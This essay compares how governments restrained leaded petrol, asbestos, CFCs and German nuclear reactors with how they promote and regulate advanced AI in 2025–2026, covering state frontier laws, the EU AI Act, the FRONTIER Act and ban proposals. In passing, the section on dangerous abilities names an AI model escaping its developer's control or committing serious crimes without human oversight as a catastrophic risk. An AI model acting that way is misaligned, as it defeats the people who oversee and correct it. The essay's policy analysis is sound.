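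By then the two main CFCs earned little. The aerosol ban had left American factories with spare capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were legal, so governments would have to create the market. DuPont also expected strict American rules with or without a treaty, and preferred a treaty that bound its European rivals. American producers had lost about 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European companies kept selling.

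Customers could afford substitutes for CFCs. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $9 to the refrigerator's cost, or less than 2%.

The science still affected the timing. In June 1986 two of DuPont's own scientists modelled continued growth in production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Yet in early March 1988 the chairman wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper. Within three weeks, after the expert panel had reported, the company announced its phase-out. DuPont acted when it did because of the panel's findings, and its commercial position kept the cost of doing so low.

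A teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) examines why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s. One answer is that it had nothing profitable to switch to. Its chemists had identified alternatives by the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding the work when the threat of regulation faded. The substitutes that made the treaty possible were developed partly because regulation was expected.

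DuPont also made lead additives, and it fought restrictions on them to the end. Needleman recalled a DuPont scientist telling him after a dinner that the company had never developed a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off, so the company would not spend $100 million on research. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the contrast with CFCs, where DuPont saw a growing market for the replacement.

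The plan did not work out entirely as DuPont hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarcer CFCs, and electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for a new solvent. One of the main substitutes, HFC-134a, is a powerful greenhouse gas, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase down the whole HFC family.

### How often warnings are wrong

The European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU body, has published two volumes of histories like these, the first in 2001 and the second, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2013. The preface to the first, quoted in the EEA's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. That is plausible for lead and asbestos.

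But the editors had chosen cases in which officials ignored a warning that proved right, so the cases cannot show how often warnings are right. The EEA asked industry for examples of needless precaution and judged none strong enough to include. Contributors had to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", which reduces hindsight but does not correct for how the cases were chosen. Maynard praised the 2001 volume's accounts in a journal review, *Late lessons from early warnings*, but found the case for heeding the warning "a little less clear" in some of them.

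The second volume tried to fill the gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Four qualified:

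- the American programme of 1976 to vaccinate everyone against a swine flu that never spread
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- American reluctance to allow food irradiation
- the planting of extra maize in 1971 against a blight that did not return

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their study does show that critics' lists were careless, but the 88 cases are complaints, not a sample of regulations, so 4 in 88 is not the error rate of precaution. Their definition also excludes costly rules against real but tiny risks, and it excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, even though vaccination rates fell. They exclude the halt in building American nuclear plants partly because economics, waste and accidents also counted against the plants, but they do not weigh these problems against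 the harm from burning coal instead.

The sociologist Allan Mazur got a very different result. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 from an earlier researcher's list and found 18 valid warnings and 13 mistaken ones, an error rate of 42%. Mazur counted alarms whether or not anyone acted on them, so his figure doesn't measure regulatory error either. He also found, usefully for regulators, that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from officials or campaigners.

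Hand-picked examples can make a whole government look reckless or timid. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) cites a comparison of 100 risks which found that neither Europe nor the United States was consistently more precautionary.

### Germany's reactors

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed 8 of its 17 reactors almost at once and decided to close the rest by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

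Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from air pollution, which the paper estimated was killing an extra 1,100 people a year, implying a value of roughly $7.6 million per death. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) publicised the estimate of deaths.

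In the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a major accident would cost €300 billion. Closing the eight reactors would justify a cost of even €3 billion a year only if it prevented one such accident every 100 years, which means a risk of 1 in 800 per reactor each year. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year.

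The death toll is a model's estimate, and nobody can name the victims. The yearly cost also falls as wind and solar power replace coal. Defenders of the phase-out can add that it was part of a political bargain that helped Germany build renewables, so the country might have had less wind power if it had kept its reactors. But none of this explains why the government closed reactors before coal plants. Television showed the explosions at Fukushima, whereas coal smoke kills people one at a time, through heart and lung diseases that have many causes.

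### Which conditions mattered

| Condition | Leaded petrol, US, 1973 | Asbestos, Britain, 1965 | CFCs, 1987 | Reactors, Germany, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Mainly in factory workers | Yes, decades after exposure | Yes, the ozone hole | Yes, in Japan |
| Traceable harm | Partly, as paint and pipes also contain lead | Yes | Probably, cause still disputed | Yes |
| Ready substitute | Yes | For many uses | Identified but not on sale | Yes, largely coal |
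| Industry able to switch | Carmakers yes, additive makers no | Mostly no | Yes | Partly, as utilities also owned coal plants |
| Power to act before full proof | Yes | Little used | Yes | Yes |

Asbestos met the first three conditions reasonably well by 1965, but Britain did not ban it fully until 1999. Leaded petrol had a substitute in 1925, and newspapers had reported the deaths of workers, but sales resumed within about a year. Visible harm and a substitute may help, but they were not enough in either case.

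The cases give more support to the last two conditions. Governments restricted lead and CFCs once a powerful company stood to gain from the restrictions, or at least to lose little, and officials had a law that let them act on incomplete evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe describe such alliances between environmentalists and business as coalitions of "the green and the greedy". In 1997 they doubted that one would form as easily around climate policy, because the costs of cutting emissions fall heavily on particular industries.

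Both conditions were present for lead in 1973 and for CFCs in 1987, so these cases cannot show which mattered more. The conditions also influence each other, since the prospect of regulation led DuPont to develop the substitutes that made it willing to switch. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. All four cases also ended in a ban, so they provide no evidence about products that met the same conditions and stayed on sale.

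Germany also met most of the conditions, and it was probably wrong to turn against the product. The conditions help explain how fast a government can make that turn, but they don't show whether it should. The turn is also not always permanent, since promotion has returned to American nuclear and offshore regulation.

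## How governments promote and restrain advanced AI

In late 2026, governments in America, Europe and Asia are still trying to get more advanced AI, whereas they eventually phased out leaded petrol and CFCs. They have also passed laws to make AI safer, but most of these govern how carefully companies develop it rather than limiting how much computing power they use or how capable their models may become.

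### Promotion in America, Europe and Asia

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed a new order that made American dominance in AI a national policy. In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of more than 90 measures, including ones to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and sell American AI abroad. Another measure was for federal experts to test leading models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

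Several states wrote AI rules while the federal government was removing its own, and the administration has repeatedly tried to override them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a compromise would have cut the ban to five years, but in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, recounts that the White House then tried to put the ban into a defence bill. When that failed, it ordered the Justice Department to act against states that had passed AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to challenge each one in court.

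In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI rules. PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warning that differing state rules could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) noted that the plan resembles Section 230, the law that shields online platforms. Republican leaders in the House welcomed the plan, while dozens of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal Trump's earlier order.

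Sacks has a point. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone. But if Congress overrides state laws without passing its own, nobody regulates the danger. The oil companies in the Boulder case are asking the Supreme Court for a similar result.

European leaders also want more AI. Xinhua reported in November 2026, in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*, that Ursula von der Leyen plans seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, costing about €30 billion. She also said Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. By comparison, five American technology companies may spend up to $828 billion this year, more than twenty times the cost of the gigafactories.

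South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, commits the government to supporting research, data centres and start-ups, and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce their risks. The science ministry is responsible for both the promotion and the regulation. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised to impose none for at least a year. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 allows officials to investigate a harmful use of AI and advise the company involved, but it has no fines and sets no penalty for ignoring the advice.

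### What the existing rules can compel

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety plan for recognising and reducing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by independent experts. According to Miller, New York's legislators dropped audits from their original bill because the industry objected.

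| Law or body | What it can compel | Incident reports due | Largest fine | Can officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety plan and incident reports | Within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plan and incident reports | Within 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety plan, incident reports and yearly audits | Within 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
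| American and British testing bodies | Nothing | Not required | None | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments, incident reports and access for official evaluators | Within 2 to 15 days, under its code of practice | 3% of worldwide sales | Yes |

The state laws have two weaknesses. A $1 million fine is small for a company the size of Meta, which takes in that much in less than three minutes. Each developer also writes its own plan, so it can promise little and comply easily, and an Illinois auditor could find that a company had fully complied with a poor plan. But publication lets outsiders compare the plans, and a developer that breaks a published promise commits an offence. Incident reports also give officials the kind of evidence that the early suits against social media companies never obtained.

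The American office that tests AI models began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce. The Trump administration took "safety" out of the name in 2025, and the office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests models when developers agree. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking some companies to give the government 30 days to review their frontier models before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The review is also voluntary, and a company could release its model whatever the reviewers found. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the technology and innovation ministry, has no legal right to see a model either.

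Voluntary testing has let officials examine models before public release. Participating companies get free expert advice and can tell customers that the government has examined their product. A developer that expected bad results would have the least reason to take part.

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives officials more power. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, must notify the European Commission, assess serious risks and reduce them. They do not need approval before release, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, have the model restricted or withdrawn. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

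In 2026 the EU also relaxed other parts of the Act to help its companies compete. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and gave makers of products that contain AI, such as medical devices, until August 2028. It left the duties for the most powerful models largely unchanged. Few of the companies subject to those duties are European, which may have made the duties easier to keep.

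### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

On 4 June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had been trying for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan said she backed the bill because of the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model.

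For three years, states could not have passed or enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still have regulated how people use one. The Future of Privacy Forum expects development and use to be hard to separate. A state might require companies to make chatbots safe for children, for example, and a company might be able to comply only by training its model differently.

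In return, Congress would have adopted much of what the three states already required. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire a licensed private auditor every six months. The auditors would have seen unredacted documents and judged whether a company had followed its plan and whether its safeguards were adequate, which is more than Illinois requires.

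Safety groups still objected to the draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation as saying that it would turn the present floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Trahan's office said that the state frontier laws would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds that industry and labour groups also opposed the draft. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements for companies.

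In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on it before or at release. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety plan and a yearly audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to give a licensed private verifier access to their records at any time.

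The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Developers could proceed unless the Secretary issued an order, which the Secretary would have to justify if the company asked for a hearing. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

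The verifiers would have to judge a company's safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million. A $20 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm. The safeguard is worth buying, but the model would pass without it because $5 billion is far more than $100 million. The more useful a model was, the fewer precautions its developer would need to take. Congress could avoid this by asking whether each additional safeguard is worth its cost, as a court does in a negligence case.

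The bill would also put the new regulator in the Department of Commerce, whose main job is to help American business grow. The Secretary would appoint the official in charge of AI security and decide whether to suspend a model. The Secretary would know how much a suspension would cost a company, but the harm it prevented might never be seen.

Neither version has become law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits.

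### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and up to 261 of the 435 House seats.

Trahan plans to strengthen the FRONTIER Act by placing independent evaluators inside the largest companies and requiring developers to report near misses as well as incidents. The government could also order specific changes to a model or pause it if its developer had failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately. Near-miss reporting could be the most useful addition, because near misses happen more often than serious accidents and could give legislators a measure of safety to consider alongside revenue and speed.

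It is less clear how much power the states will keep. Trahan praises the laws in California, New York and Illinois and warns that the ten-year ban would have eliminated them. The July version of her own bill also contained a preemption clause, and her office's summary names those three laws as its target. Unlike the ban, her bill would replace the state requirements with federal ones. Hashim expects next year's bill to have a narrower preemption clause, which would leave states freer to keep stricter rules. He also expects it to require testing and approval of the most powerful models, so developers would have to wait for approval instead of proceeding by default.

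Trump can still veto any of this. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. By Hashim's early count, Democrats would need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 senators and 29 House members to override a veto. They could also attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump needs. Hashim thinks Trump might simply sign an AI bill, since he hates losing and AI companies have begun to soften their opposition.

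Democrats also disagree among themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between those who preferred compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency empowered to police AI developers, which would separate regulation from promotion. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the journalist Casey Newton, who recalls that Congress also debated social media for years after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation, so judges and juries had to do most of the regulating.

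Voters have meanwhile restricted AI activity themselves by limiting data centre construction, whereas none of the frontier laws limits how much computing power a company may use. According to Trahan, ten states held more than 40 local votes on data centres, and opponents of unlimited building won all but one. Hashim cites Goldman Sachs's warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. But people mostly voted over electricity and local development, so the limits are not designed to reduce the risk from powerful models. Newton also points out that companies can build in another state or country instead. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts still expect heavy capital spending on AI in 2027, but technology shares fell by $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote,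 according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

### Dangerous abilities inside a promoted technology

Governments that promote AI still treat some of its possible abilities as hazards to prevent. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model helping with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Many customers of AI companies want better models, but hardly any would openly ask for one that is better at designing a pathogen.

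Cryptography protects bank transfers, medical records and state secrets, and AI has become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in it. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. The NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

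On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies said that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The NSA's request resembles the rules for smallpox research, but WHO's member states agreed to those rules, whereas the NSA could apparently only ask. A mathematical result is also harder to contain than a virus in a freezer, because another laboratory with a good enough model can rediscover it. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped found modern cryptography, made this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She supports careful disclosure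 but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

Her case is strong when a better code is ready, because engineers can replace a weak one only if they know about it. If replacement would take years, early publication would help attackers first. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging the question. It both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay secret. Its similar dispute with academic cryptographers in the late 1970s ended in an arrangement for them to submit papers voluntarily before publication.

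### Attempts to avert advanced AI as a whole

Some politicians want to treat all of the most advanced AI this way. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In early December, Newsweek reported that Sanders had repeated the demand in a Senate speech (*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

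Reason magazine summed up its objection in the title of a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill has to cover earlier systems because a ban on only finished superintelligence might come too late. But the traits that might lead to superintelligence, such as skill at planning or programming, are also what customers pay for. The new policy on dangerous pathogen research has the same problem, though far fewer people work with enhanced viruses.

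A broad ban would also give up or delay benefits such as the longer lives that Bostrom hopes for. Casar has since made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without much human help. But AI companies already use their models to write code for the next ones, so legislators would have to decide how much AI help to allow.

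On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence, they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

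The suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm has not happened. A judge may also think that halting an industry is a decision for Congress, much as the oil companies argue that juries should not set energy policy. And a warning is not an admission of wrongdoing; drug companies routinely warn about side effects. But if the case gets past the first stage, the companies may have to hand over internal documents about the risks, which could matter to legislators even if the plaintiffs lose.

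### Whether rivals would go on anyway

The most common objection to restraint is that China would continue if America stopped. A simple model shows when this argument works. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards advanced AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 6, and if both race, each gains 5. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. Each country that races also adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which both countries would lose *L* each. The table gives the first country's expected result.

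| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −0.1*L* |
| Race | 10 − 0.1*L* | 5 − 0.2*L* |

If *L* is 30, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both end up with −1 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. If *L* is 45, each does best by copying the other, so it would hold back if it could be sure that its rival was doing the same. In that case, the countries need to check on each other more than they need to outrun each other. If *L* is 60, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races, because the added danger outweighs the gain from racing. The objection therefore depends on how large a catastrophe people expect.

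American and Chinese leaders have at least started to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, by Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump called for some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement mentioned this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, by Voice of America.

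These talks are evidence that China is willing to discuss some restraint, but not that either country would slow down. Neither government has promised to train smaller models, build fewer data centres or admit inspectors. Promises without inspections can also be broken in secret, as the Soviet Union showed by running a biological weapons programme after agreeing to ban such weapons. Inspections might be easier for AI, because a large data centre is hard to hide and uses as much electricity as a city, but inspectors would still need a way to find out what its computers were doing.

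People also use the rivalry argument against much milder rules. Trahan complains that the administration treats even basic transparency requirements as a surrender to China. She replies that California's law has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the world's leading AI companies. That is good evidence that publishing a safety plan does AI companies little harm, but less than a year under a disclosure law cannot show how a pause would affect them.

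Foreign competition can also lead companies to support an international agreement, as it did with DuPont and CFCs. An American AI developer that expected Congress to limit its models would have a reason to want the same limits on Chinese models.

### AI and the five conditions for a turn

AI only partly meets the conditions that seemed to matter for lead, asbestos, CFCs and German reactors. People can see data centres and rising electricity bills, but not the risk of extinction that company leaders warned about in 2023. Developers that run models on their own computers can often trace a harmful use to a particular account, but nobody can do this reliably for a model that people download and run themselves.

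General-purpose models have no ready substitute. Specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, could provide some of the medical benefits with less danger, but they cannot write programs or answer customers' questions. Companies could accept a limit on new capabilities more easily than a ban on AI, because they could keep selling their existing models. Alphabet and Meta also earn most of their money from advertising, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business, and investors value them for what they expect future models to do.

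OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit law. Large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones, and some of their staff sincerely worry about the risks, so commercial interest and concern about safety could combine to support regulation, as they did in the removal of CFCs. So far, the companies have supported rules about how to build powerful models carefully. No company has yet appeared that would gain from limiting how powerful the models are, as General Motors gained from removing lead from gasoline.

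The fifth condition is the power to act before proof is complete. The European Commission has a version of this power, but American officials lack a clear equivalent for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would provide one only for imminent catastrophes.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an accident that frightens politicians but falls short of an existential catastrophe. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters after the midterms that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

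Others think a disaster is neither necessary nor desirable. Public concern has grown quickly in 2026 without one, and lost jobs could turn more people against AI. They also argue that politicians could wait for most earlier disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at risk, while an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one. Skeptics reply that people seldom act on an abstract forecast and need to feel a danger before they take it seriously. Detailed fictional scenarios might help them feel it without anyone getting hurt.

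The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because governments took the bomb seriously before the first test but responded by building it. Fear of a technology can speed up its development if leaders fear a rival getting it first more than they fear the technology itself.

There might also be no warning before a catastrophe, or a warning might not lead to better policy. Suppose one in ten serious AI accidents would kill everyone. The first accident would then have a 10% chance of doing so, and if politicians needed three accidents before they acted, the chance that one of the three would kill everyone would be 27%. The makers of leaded petrol deflected blame for the factory deaths of 1924 onto the workers, and an AI company could similarly blame an attack on the criminal who used its model. The Fukushima nuclear accident did change German policy, but probably for the worse.

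The thalidomide disaster led to a better drug law partly because a bill already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, and his bill was close to failing when news broke in 1962 of children injured by the drug. Congress passed a version of it within three months. Democrats now plan to call AI executives to testify and to introduce bills that Trump may well veto. One of their aims, according to AsiaOne, is to build support for action in case AI causes serious harm.
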